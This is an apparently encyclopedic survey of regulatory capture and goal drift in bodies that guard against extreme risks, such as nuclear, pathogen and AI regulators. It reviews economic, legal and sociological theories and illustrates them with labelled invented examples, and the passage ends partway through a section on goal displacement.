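# Regulatory capture and goal drift in institutions that guard against extreme risks

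## What capture and goal drift are, and why extreme risks are a hard case

Regulatory capture and goal drift are two ways in which a public body can stop serving its founding purpose. In capture, the organisations it oversees influence it to serve their own interests. In goal drift, its working aims move away from its founding purpose, even without outside pressure. Scholars developed the idea of capture between the 1950s and the 1970s, largely by studying American commissions that set prices or limited competition among railways, hauliers, airlines and broadcasters.

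Some public bodies guard against extreme risks: catastrophes that would kill or ruin lives on a national or global scale, up to human extinction, and that occur rarely or have never occurred. These bodies include nuclear safety regulators, the offices that oversee research on dangerous pathogens, and the institutes that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI systems. They can go wrong in the same ways as a railway commission, but their failures are harder to detect, and a failure discovered late may lead to a disaster from which there is no recovery.

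### Regulatory capture

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research gives a broad and a narrow definition of regulatory capture, both quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Under the broad definition, capture is the process by which special interests influence state action "in any of its forms". This includes nearly all successful lobbying, even lobbying that leaves the public better off, so it is of little use for distinguishing agencies that work well from those that don't. Under the narrow definition, capture occurs when regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. That excludes most bodies that deal with extreme risks, because few of them regulate monopolies.

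Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a more demanding test. They define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the law itself or in how officials apply it. A rule that suits the industry is not enough to show capture, because the industry may have been lucky, officials may have made a mistake or followed their own preferences, or the rule may serve everyone, including the firms. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring evidence of intent will make scholars miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

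This test separates lobbying, which is an attempt to influence policy, from capture, which is an outcome. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence on American AI policy, makes a similar distinction. It does not count influence as capture if the public is not harmed, or a bad policy as capture if no firm influenced it. Corruption is also distinct from capture. An inspector who takes money to pass one plant is corrupt, though his agency may be sound, while a whole agency can come to think like the firms it oversees without a bribe or even a conscious decision.

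Capture is hardest to distinguish from honest agreement with industry. Firms often know more than the regulator, and sometimes they are right, which is why Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. A captured agency and a persuaded one look the same in data on who asked for what and who got it. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, raises this objection to Susan Webb Yackee's chapter on rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation between 2002 and 2005. Yackee inferred capture where industry participated heavily and consistently got its way against other political actors, but she did not say what the public interest required. Wallach's objection seems right, and it also applies to much casual talk about captured regulators.

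Capture also comes in degrees. In the conclusion to their volume, Moss and Carpenter reject the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators, because they find the evidence for it unconvincing. They call capture weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. The word "weak" can mislead when the risks are extreme. Having no regulation of nuclear reactors, for example, would be so bad that an agency could constantly serve the operators and still count as weakly captured.

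### Goal drift

Goal drift is a lasting shift in an institution's aims away from its founding purpose, whether or not its legal mandate changes. An inspectorate has drifted if it began by looking for dangerous reactors and now mainly counts completed forms. An agency has also drifted if a later government has quietly redirected it to another purpose.

An institution can change its aims without drifting. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, point out that many governments' pandemic plans, including New Zealand's, focused narrowly on influenza, although experts had warned of coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak. A health ministry that widened such a plan would have changed its aims and served its purpose better. A revision is justified when new knowledge shows that the old aims no longer serve the purpose, and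 those with authority over the institution make the change openly and give reasons. It is drift when the institution stops serving its purpose and the new aims suit its staff, the firms it oversees or the government of the day. Boyd and Wilson see a need for both change and stability, noting that institutions are better at defending their processes than at examining them, but that long projects need some rigidity to be completed.

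Capture and goal drift are even harder to tell apart when a body has a dual mandate, meaning a duty both to promote an activity and to keep it safe. Because both are founding purposes, officials can give more and more weight to promotion without breaking the law. Wei and colleagues list an agency that achieves only one half of its dual mandate among the possible outcomes of capture. That term fits if firms pushed for the result, but goal drift is the better term if promotion simply brought quicker and more visible results than safety work did.

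### The benchmark problem

Identifying capture or goal drift means comparing what an institution did with what it would have done if it had served its purpose. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so any claim about it has to be supported by argument.

Carpenter and Moss mention two ways to measure the public interest but do not choose between them. One relies on the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and the other adds up costs and benefits as welfare economists do. They ask anyone who alleges capture to put forward a "defeasible model" of the public interest, meaning one definite enough for others to show it wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that model and towards the special interest, and that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the movement. In ProMarket, Carpenter has suggested a more practical standard: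 the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. This works where the law is precise, but it works badly for a dual mandate, because the statute supports both goals, and it fails where the industry helped write the statute.

Wallach doubts that anyone can meet the full test without controversy. The closest case Carpenter and Moss can offer is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry into American air transport, and even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. Wallach adds that in politics, people who allege capture can avoid explaining why a policy is bad by dismissing anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests. His warning is fair to people who use the word without stating a benchmark.

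Such disputes are harder to settle for extreme risks. When Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 distinct goals, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. Even people who agreed on the goal could disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose one engineer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure at one in ten thousand and a colleague puts it at one in ten million. The engineer may think an inspection regime is reckless while the colleague thinks the same regime is wasteful. Both may be honest, and there is no record of past disasters to show whose estimate is closer.

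### Who can capture a body

Most writers on capture focus on regulated firms. Carpenter and Moss do too, but they treat "regulated industry" as shorthand and allow that other interests can distort regulation in the same way. Bodies that guard against extreme risks face pressure from regulated firms, ministries that promote the industry, political leaders, and those who advocate or fund caution.

A ministry that promotes an industry outranks the industry's regulator and may control its budget and senior appointments. This was the case in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, when the nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In such cases, firms have little need to lobby the regulator, because the ministry already shares their goals.

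Whether a political leader can "capture" an agency depends on the benchmark used to judge the agency. Wallach recounts a chapter on American mine safety in which Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer describe "conditional forbearance". The agency goes easier on mining firms when the government favours business, and enforces the rules more strictly after an accident shocks the public. They argue that critics mistake a choice that voters sanctioned for domination by the industry. This is a good argument for mines, but it is weaker for extreme risks because many of the people in danger can't vote in the country concerned.

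Groups that want more caution than the public does could also capture an institution. Carpenter and Moss give the example of unions or activists who value safety or the environment more highly than the public does. A body that draws its staff and money from people who consider a technology very dangerous could come to give too little weight to its benefits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, observes that many groups besides the technology industry would try to sway such a regulator, and that they have a legitimate right to argue for their interests. The same test applies to these groups as to firms, even if their intentions are good.

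### What sets extreme-risk bodies apart

A year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the institution's safeguards worked, the danger was never there, or everyone was lucky. Staff and the politicians who fund them therefore need something else to count, such as licences processed or exercises held, and raising those counts can replace the institution's original purpose. The difficulty of seeing success mainly encourages goal drift, but firms that want the institution's budget cut can also use it as an argument.

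Feedback is rare as well. Ordinary safety regulators are corrected after accidents. In American mining, for example, new legislation has generally followed disasters that made the news. Boyd and Wilson note that learning by experience is not possible for very rare risks, and nobody would be left to investigate a human extinction. With so little feedback, a mistaken aim can persist for decades. This again favours drift, and it prolongs capture that has already begun.

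Regulators are most vulnerable to capture where they lack expertise. Dickinson describes two such gaps in AI regulation. Agencies struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and even a well-staffed agency lacks working knowledge of how firms tune and deploy their systems. Officials turn to the firms for help, and the firms describe the problem in ways that suit them, often by offering their own internal practices as the standard for everyone.

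Secrecy makes both capture and goal drift more likely, because it keeps out people who might notice them. Some secrecy is justified, since a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But Boyd and Wilson found in 2021 that New Zealand kept its whole national risk register, apparently covering 42 risks, from the public. The government released a partial summary of the terrorism entry only after the Christchurch mosque attacks, when a journalist requested it. The summary rated the threat "very high" after the attacks, but outsiders could not tell what the rating had been before. The British government did publish a register, so readers could see that it mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter.

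Finally, many of the people whom these bodies protect are foreign or not yet born. Dickinson, following the economist Mancur Olson, argues that capture happens partly because each firm has a great deal to gain from a rule, while each member of the public has little to lose and so doesn't get involved. Future people cannot get involved at all. Their absence favours capture, and it also means that few people protest when a body shifts its attention towards problems that matter before the next election.

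These differences limit what one can borrow from existing research. Dal Bó, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Regulatory capture*, remarked that most work explicitly about capture grew out of the regulation of utilities. Electricity customers can see when their bills go up, but the public gets no such notice when the chance of a pandemic rises.

### Too lax and too strict

A biosafety office can be too lax, for example by approving a dangerous experiment based on the laboratory's own risk assessment. It can also be too strict, for example by holding up a sound vaccine for years because officials are blamed for accidents but never for delay.

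Capture can produce rules that protect established firms, or it can weaken the rules that constrain them. The early theorists worried about rules that protected established firms by keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement, and they believe that most of the alarm of recent decades concerns this kind. Writers on AI disagree about which to expect. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape rules that entrench them, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* holds that the industry has been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors. These claims are partly compatible, because a company that never asks for a new rule may still shape one that is already coming so that rivals find it harder to meet.

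If rules are too lax, the mistake may be impossible to undo. That is a reason to lean towards caution, but strict rules carry risks too. Dickinson argues that premature rules can lock in early designs and stifle experiment. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, warn that public anxiety about AI could lead to rushed and counter-productive regulation, or damage the international cooperation that other dangers also require. They also worry that governments could seize on simple technical fixes as symbolic action, giving later policy-makers a false sense of security because these measures are laxer than they look.

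### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show how a mechanism could work and what it assumes, but not that it operates in any real agency. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually with stakes far smaller than an official faces. Statistical studies find patterns across many decisions but seldom establish intent. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss give an example from workplace safety. Large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust standard once they had complied with it, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. But inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

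Accident inquiries can obtain internal documents and testimony that no scholar would get. But they are held only after a failure, so they don't cover agencies under which nothing went wrong. The failure alone also doesn't reveal the cause. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, cautioned that it was still unclear whether capture or simple ineptitude had contributed.

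Institutional histories come closest to showing intent, if the historian reads widely. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come round to the railways' view. Scholars long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it proves only that one man with an interest in the matter predicted capture. Scholars also often cited the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band as a case of broadcasters shutting out rivals. David Moss and Jonathan Decker went through the record and found that engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had opposed the expansion, while some broadcasters were among its strongest supporters.

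Wei and colleagues used interviews because they can reveal dealings that leave no public trace. But interviews record what people believe about influence, and cannot by themselves confirm that it occurred. Official documents reliably show what powers and duties a body has on paper, but only the other kinds of evidence can show whether its officials use those powers.

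## How capture works: the theories

Theories of capture differ mainly over what an industry has to do to get a regulator to serve its interests. In the oldest theory, it only has to wait. In later ones, it buys political support or does favours for officials, and in some of the most recent, it needs no deal.

### Commissions that grow old

The political scientist Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), argued that American regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger at an industry builds for years, often decades, until Congress passes a law, usually a vague compromise. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with more money and better lawyers. The people who campaigned for the law assume they have won and turn to other causes. Without their support, the commission learns to avoid fights. It settles into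 precedent and routine, and its members come to see themselves as the industry's managers instead of its police. In old age it mainly protects existing firms, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

The loss of public attention is enough to cause this decline without anyone planning it. But Bernstein generalised from a handful of commissions, most of them economic regulators, and other agencies need not decline the same way. His life cycle also can't explain an agency that favoured the industry from the start, the case that interested the economists who came next.

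### Regulation as a purchase

The economists began from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule would cost ten firms $10 million a year each and be worth $4 a year to each of 50 million residents. The residents together have twice as much at stake as the firms. But each firm has enough at stake to justify hiring its own lobbyist, while no resident will spend a day lobbying for $4, especially since residents get the benefit whether or not they help (the free-rider problem).

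The Chicago economist George Stigler concluded in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The word "capture" suggests that an agency once served the public, whereas Stigler thought politicians usually designed the regulation for the industry from the start.

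In this account, an industry wants to use the state's power to coerce. The state can pay subsidies out of taxes, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and enforce fixed prices. Stigler expected industries to want control over entry more than cash, and he used American oil import quotas to explain why. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, though half that sum in cash might have suited the industry equally well. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted.

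The industry gives the party in power votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers, in return for favours. Voters put up little resistance, because learning about each policy would take more effort than the savings would justify. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and cannot win an election with the votes of people who mildly disliked one favour or another.

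Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms in operation also fell, from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although road freight was growing fast. Stigler thought it was useless to scold officials for such results, and that reformers would have to change a commission's political support and reward its members for something other than their services to the industry.

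In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. One difficulty was that consumers and environmentalists were winning regulation that industries had fought. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) addressed this by modeling officials as balancing one group against another.

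An official in Peltzman's model gains political support from the industry as its profit rises and loses support from customers as the price rises. The official raises the price until another small increase would lose as much support from customers as it would gain from the industry. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a slightly lower price costs firms almost nothing, but customers still notice the saving. The official therefore sets a price below the one the industry would choose. In this model, capture is a matter of degree, and the outcome depends on how clearly each group can see its gains or losses.

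Some readers concluded from the economists' work that regulation does more harm than the problems it addresses. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) argues that this is true in some cases but not all, and credits Stigler with starting the political analysis of regulation but not with settling it. This seems fair, because Stigler's argument explains why industries have an advantage but doesn't show how large it is in any given agency.

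### Officials who hide what they know

In Stigler's and Peltzman's accounts, the agency delivers what politicians have promised. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in a journal in 1991), Laffont and Tirole asked how a firm could win over an agency even if the politicians above it were honest.

Their model has three parties: a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and the firm knows which. The agency investigates, and with some fixed probability it learns the truth; otherwise it learns nothing. If it does learn the truth, it can prove it to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot invent a finding. Congress observes the firm's costs and output, but depends on the agency for evidence about the firm's technology.

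An efficient firm gains if Congress stays ignorant. It can pass as inefficient, work less hard at cutting costs, and keep a payment meant for a firm with worse technology. Laffont and Tirole call this gain an informational rent. An inefficient firm earns no rent either way, so it has no reason to pay for silence. Collusion between firm and agency is therefore a danger only when the agency holds proof that the firm is efficient. It does not pay if

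(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ R.

Here R is the rent the firm would lose if the truth came out. The official earns s₁ for reporting the proof and s₀ for reporting nothing. λ is the waste involved in doing favours. The firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the official something he values at one dollar, because bribes carry a risk of prosecution and most officials would rather have cash than favours such as dinners. When the condition holds, compensating the official for his lost reward would cost the firm at least as much as his silence is worth to it.

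Laffont and Tirole regard bribes as uncommon and think the hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers is more pervasive. They also mention friendship, political contributions and a firm's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a firm may prefer jobs to bribes for reasons other than the law. Everyone can see which former officials the firm hires, so current officials have reason to believe that it will reward leniency.

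In a hypothetical safety case, an inspector discovers that a plant needs a retrofit costing $100 million, and nobody else outside the firm knows. The firm would spend up to $100 million to keep the finding quiet, but only 10% of what it spends reaches the inspector as something he values, mainly a better career later. The firm can therefore make silence worth up to $10 million to him, so the condition requires honesty to be worth at least that much.

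Few governments would pay an inspector a bonus of that size. Suppose the government punishes concealment instead, and detects it 5% of the time. If the inspector weighs only expected gains and losses, and keeps the favours even when caught, 5% of the penalty must come to at least $10 million. The penalty would then have to be at least $200 million, which no official can pay.

The government can lower the necessary penalty by changing the other terms:

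| Change to the invented example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $200 million |
| The government pays $80 million of the cost, so the firm has only $20 million at stake | $40 million |
| Limits on later jobs in the industry cut the share that reaches the inspector from 10% to 1% | $20 million |
| A second inspector raises the chance of detection from 5% to 50% | $20 million |
| All three changes together | $400,000 |

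No single change reduces the penalty to an amount an official could pay, but the three together reduce it to roughly the value of a good pension. The second inspector helps only if he is independent, because two colleagues who share an office and hope for jobs at the same firm may both keep the secret. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later developed the argument for dividing regulators in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999).

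The government can also reduce the inspector's discretion. If the law requires every plant of a certain age to fit the equipment or close, his finding no longer affects the outcome, so he has nothing to sell. But plants that never needed the retrofit must pay for it too.

Laffont and Tirole's own model includes a similar loss. Congress prevents collusion partly by shrinking the rent, which it does by giving the firm a contract closer to simple reimbursement, with weaker incentives to cut costs. Everyone bears this loss even though nobody exchanges favours. Laffont and Tirole therefore call visible attempts at capture the "tip of the iceberg" and locate the larger part in the rules that exist to prevent them, so an investigator who finds no bribes has not shown that capture does no harm.

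The model also corrects a simple reading of Olson. The agency's power lies in withholding information, so it is useful only to groups that benefit when Congress is ignorant. Consumers who want efficient production have no influence in the model, even if they organise, because Congress already rewards the agency for telling the truth. By the same logic, people who live near a dangerous plant and want the inspector's findings published would gain nothing by paying him.

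All of this assumes that Congress wants to know the truth, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. It fails if the agency reports to a ministry that promotes the industry, because even a better-paid inspector would then be reporting his findings to officials who don't want them.

### Capture without a bargain

Wagner (2010) argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that an industry can dominate even officials who are already doing their honest best, on whom rewards and penalties have no effect. She traced the problem to reforms of the 1970s, when American campaigners won open records, wider participation in rulemaking and easier access to the courts. The campaigners wanted to end private deals between regulators and well-connected insiders, but nobody limited what participants could submit.

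An American agency writing a rule must by law "consider" all the comments it receives. A firm with enough money can wear down its opponents by sending letters, technical memoranda, formal comments, petitions for reconsideration and notices of appeal, and by making telephone calls, for as long as the process lasts. The agency's staff fall behind, and so do public-interest groups, which can't afford the experts they would need to read it all. Once those groups drop out, nobody is left to challenge the firm's figures.

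Wagner calls the lack of limits on submissions "filter failure", and argues that it can cause capture even if no participant is trying to manipulate the agency. Each firm may submit another report only because its lawyers want every argument on the record in case of an appeal. Agencies can also overwhelm outsiders by burying a decision in technical detail. Wagner expects the problem to be worst where the issues are highly technical and hard to translate into dangers that the public and the press can recognise.

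Information capture can also happen when there is too little information. An agency that can't afford its own tests may accept the firm's results. Even if its staff read every page, they may have no second source to check the results against. Such an agency needs its own laboratories and specialists, and limits on submissions would not help it.

The legal scholar James Kwak examined whom regulators trust in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). According to the summary in ProMarket, he argued that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual status, and people they know socially. Kwak also argued that the financial industry won regulators over before the 2008 financial crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public.

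The same could happen to a reactor inspector. He may have studied in the same department as the plant's engineers. He may also admire their skill and see them every month, but never meet the people who would lose their homes in an accident. When a measurement is ambiguous, he gives the engineers the benefit of the doubt. He would do so even with no prospect of a job at the plant, so a ban on later employment there would not change his decision.

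Kwak (2013) wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the hard part of proving cultural capture is distinguishing it from ordinary ideology, since an official may favour light regulation because of his general view of the world. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that every regulatory decision has more than enough possible causes and that data on officials' social lives are scarce. Researchers could make progress by keeping the argument fixed and changing who presents it. If officials accept a claim from an admired engineer but reject it from a campaigner with the same evidence, status has influenced them and ideology alone can't explain the difference.

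### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that some rules last because two very different groups want them, even if the groups never meet. His example was the American laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason for the law. Bootleggers want to keep the ban because they profit when their legal competitors close for the day.

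In the late 1970s, for example, American environmental rules effectively required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups sincerely wanted cleaner air. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep their customers, and the rules helped them because power stations might have met a simple emissions limit by buying cleaner coal from the west.

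Laffont and Tirole found a similar alliance in their model. If production causes pollution, a firm and local environmentalists can become "objective accomplices" because both gain when Congress does not know the firm's true costs. The firm keeps its rent, and the environmentalists get lower output. The alliance breaks down if Congress can close the plant, since stronger environmentalists may then put the firm out of business.

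For bodies that guard against extreme risks, the Baptists would be scientists and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be established firms that can afford precautions their smaller rivals cannot. A licence for work on dangerous pathogens may protect the public and also enrich the few laboratories that hold one. A useful test is whether a rule less favourable to them would protect the public equally well.

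### The standard of proof

Stigler's theory predicts barriers to entry, while the other accounts can also explain weak rules and enforcement. A critic who switches between them can therefore find capture anywhere, reading strict rules as protection for established firms and lax ones as a sign that the agency has become too lenient. To make a theory testable, its proponents have to specify beforehand which rules firms will favour. Established firms can be expected to favour strict rules if they fear new competitors and can comply more cheaply than those competitors, and weak rules if no newcomers threaten them and a rule would cost every firm about the same.

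Carpenter and Moss object that scholars have often inferred capture from who benefits from a policy, without proving that the industry intended or caused the result. Their standard, set out in the previous section, requires evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from a stated public benchmark.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits shows how hard this standard is to meet. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which threatened railways most on short journeys. Stigler found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern is consistent with railway influence, but it does not show what the railways did. A state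 concerned only with protecting its highways would also allow heavier trucks on better roads.

Truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence of capture than the statistics. Both states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A loaded truck wears out the road equally in either case, so protecting the roads doesn't explain the difference. The difference was what the railways wanted, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it. Documents showing that the railways lobbied for the rule would complete the case.

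In his other test, Stigler examined when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians. He expected larger and more urban occupations to get licences sooner. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

If Wagner is right, an industry can take control of a rule without trying to. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because their definition requires intent. Requiring intent makes sense when the aim is to assign blame, but it matters less to someone designing an agency, who has to prevent the damage whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

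### Predictions for rare disasters

The problem Olson describes is worse when a disaster is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a catastrophe gives each of 300 million people a one in ten million chance of dying in any year, and that each person values their life at $10 million. The danger costs the population $300 million a year, but only one dollar per person. Hardly anyone will write to a politician about a risk that small, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

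In Peltzman's model, officials respond to what voters notice. Voters can't see a small change in the probability of a disaster, so each relaxation of the rules pleases the industry and loses almost no public support. The model thus implies that rules will stay close to what the industry wants in quiet times and tighten suddenly after an accident. Bernstein's life cycle follows a similar pattern, but renewal depends on a scandal, and with an extreme risk the first scandal may be the catastrophe.

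Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will accept or even request precautions that keep newcomers out, whether or not these reduce the danger. It therefore gives no general reason to expect lax regulation. An office that regulates dangerous research could end up with licences that are hard to obtain while safety remains poor.

The 5% chance of detection in the retrofit example may be far too high. If only an accident would expose the concealment, and the plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, the chance of exposure over 30 years is about 0.3%. The necessary penalty then rises from $200 million to about $3.3 billion. Laffont and Tirole's condition implies that penalties will work badly against concealed dangers unless someone checks the inspector's work before anything goes wrong.

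Wagner's and Kwak's accounts imply that honest mistakes also last longer when accidents are rare. With few accidents to study, officials must rely on calculations, and the industry usually has the most detailed ones. If officials and engineers are both wrongly confident in these calculations, years without an accident will seem to confirm their view. Kwak's mechanism can also produce the opposite error, in which officials who come from a movement that fears the technology overrate the danger for just as long.

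An accident abroad would help distinguish between these accounts. On Peltzman's view, a frightened public would push officials to tighten the rules at home. If cultural capture is at work, officials would adopt local engineers' reasons why such an accident could not happen at home, and tighten the rules only as far as those engineers think sensible.

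## How goals drift: the theories

Theories of capture start with an industry that wants something, but an agency can lose its purpose without pressure from any firm. Its officials may have views of their own, new politicians may take over, or years of routine may change what everyone inside considers normal. Political scientists have mostly studied officials and politicians, while sociologists have studied routine.

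### Agencies that depart from the law

Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency carries out a policy different from the one its founders enacted. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that a legislature can fail to correct this drift even if it sees everything the agency does.

A hypothetical legislature with two chambers regulates dangerous laboratories, on a scale of strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban). One chamber's ideal is 4 and the other's is 8. Each wants policy as close as possible to its ideal, and neither can pass a law alone. There are no rules at first, and the chambers agree to enact a 7. The chamber that prefers 4 accepts this because 7 is three points from its ideal, while 0 is four points away. But officials at the agency enforcing the law think 5 is about right, so they inspect and license laboratories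 at that level.

The chamber whose ideal is 8 wants to restore the policy to 7. The chamber whose ideal is 4 blocks any correction, because the policy is now one point from its ideal instead of three, a gain it never had to ask the agency for. The officials would have been equally safe from correction at any point between 4 and 8, because any move away from 7 within that range brings policy closer to one chamber's ideal.

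If the agency went as low as 3, both chambers would want stricter rules and could pass a new law. That law would not get back to 7, because the chamber at 4 would compare each proposal with the existing 3 and reject anything above 5. By changing the starting point, the agency has broken up the coalition that made the original deal.

The main example was American air pollution law. Courts read the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 as requiring the government to stop clean areas from becoming significantly dirtier, a result that McCubbins and colleagues think the legislators had not expected. The politicians disagreed too much to undo it, but in 1977 they demanded a fuller written record and clearer reasons from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in future. The case fits the model well, though this depends on inferring from the public record what each politician wanted.

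If repair is unreliable, founders should constrain the agency from the start. A precise law is best, but legislators often don't know enough to write one. They can instead choose procedures that favour the groups they meant to help, for example by deciding who has to prove that a product is safe or dangerous. Compulsory notices and hearings slow the agency down, so politicians hear of a change before it happens. The groups that benefit from the law can raise a "fire alarm" when the agency strays, so politicians don't have to inspect it constantly.

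These devices do not always work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, an American public health insurance programme, pays to physicians. In the public consultation, the agency responded more to physicians who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help.

Fire alarms are a poor fit for extreme risks, because many of the beneficiaries are not yet born and cannot complain. McCubbins and colleagues also expect politicians not to mind drift once the group behind a policy has disappeared. That may be acceptable for a farm subsidy, but a body that protects future people has no such group from the start.

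### Politicians who come later

In a commentary published alongside the 1989 article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle identified the next legislature as a second threat to the founders' deal. Shepsle returned to this threat in 1992 and called it coalitional drift, which happens when later politicians redirect an agency away from what its founders enacted.

Suppose an election moves the two chambers from 4 and 8 to 2 and 4. The agency's response depends on how its founders designed it. An insulated agency has its own income, and its heads serve long terms and cannot lose their posts over policy. It follows its officials' judgement and carries out 5 both before and after the election. A responsive agency must carry out the law as written, which is 7, unless both chambers tell it otherwise. Before the election the chambers can't agree on any change, so the agency follows the law. Afterwards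 they agree on, say, 3, and the agency carries that out instead.

| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law | 7 | 7 |
| Insulated agency | 5 | 5 |
| Responsive agency | 7 | 3 |

The insulated agency is always two points from the founding law, while the responsive one starts exactly on it and ends up four points away. Insulation therefore protects against drift caused by a new majority but allows drift caused by the officials themselves. If the founders care about the average distance over time, insulation is better for them only if the new majority governs for more than half the period. Founders who expect to lose power soon should accept independent-minded officials, while founders who expect to stay in power should keep the agency under close control.

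Insulation is also weaker than the table suggests. Both new chambers think 5 is too strict, so they could pass a law that lowers the standard. The chamber at 4 would accept anything between 3 and 5. Long terms and a separate income protect officials from threats to their jobs and budgets, but legislators can still change the law. Later majorities have abolished offices for future generations.

The difficulty of passing laws protects agencies more in some countries than in others. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing jointly as McNollgast, explain in a later survey, *The Political Economy of Law*, that a government in which many actors can block a law keeps its commitments well but adapts badly. The United States has many such actors and the United Kingdom has few. The same charter would therefore protect an agency better in the United States, but it would also be harder to amend there if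 it proved mistaken.

In *The political economy of state reform*, Shepsle (1999) calls attempts to wall policy off from politics "a doomed strategy". He tells a parable about an old farmer who is tempted to eat the goose that lays golden eggs, since he won't live to enjoy many more of them. Custom requires his eldest son's help, and the son, who will inherit the farm, refuses. Shepsle concludes that senior officials should depend on juniors who have careers ahead of them, and that politicians should depend on parties and associations that will outlast them.

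This lengthens a short horizon, but not enough for the rarest disasters. A junior official with 30 years left to serve has only a 3% chance of being in office for a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years, so he has little to lose by helping to sacrifice the institution's long-term value for short-term gain.

The example also doesn't explain why the officials wanted a 5. Economists have variously assumed that officials want bigger budgets, more power or an easier life, and *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) reports a general consensus that nobody knows what a typical bureaucrat wants. Sociologists have looked for the answer in the work officials do.

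### Procedures that replace the purpose

Robert Merton's essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) describes goal displacement, in which an organisation's procedures, its survival or some measurable proxy replace its purpose. A large organisation reasonably wants its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and makes promotion and pensions depend on doing so. Over the years, the staff come to feel that the rules are right in themselves. When a case comes up that the people who wrote the rules never imagined, the staff apply the rules anyway.

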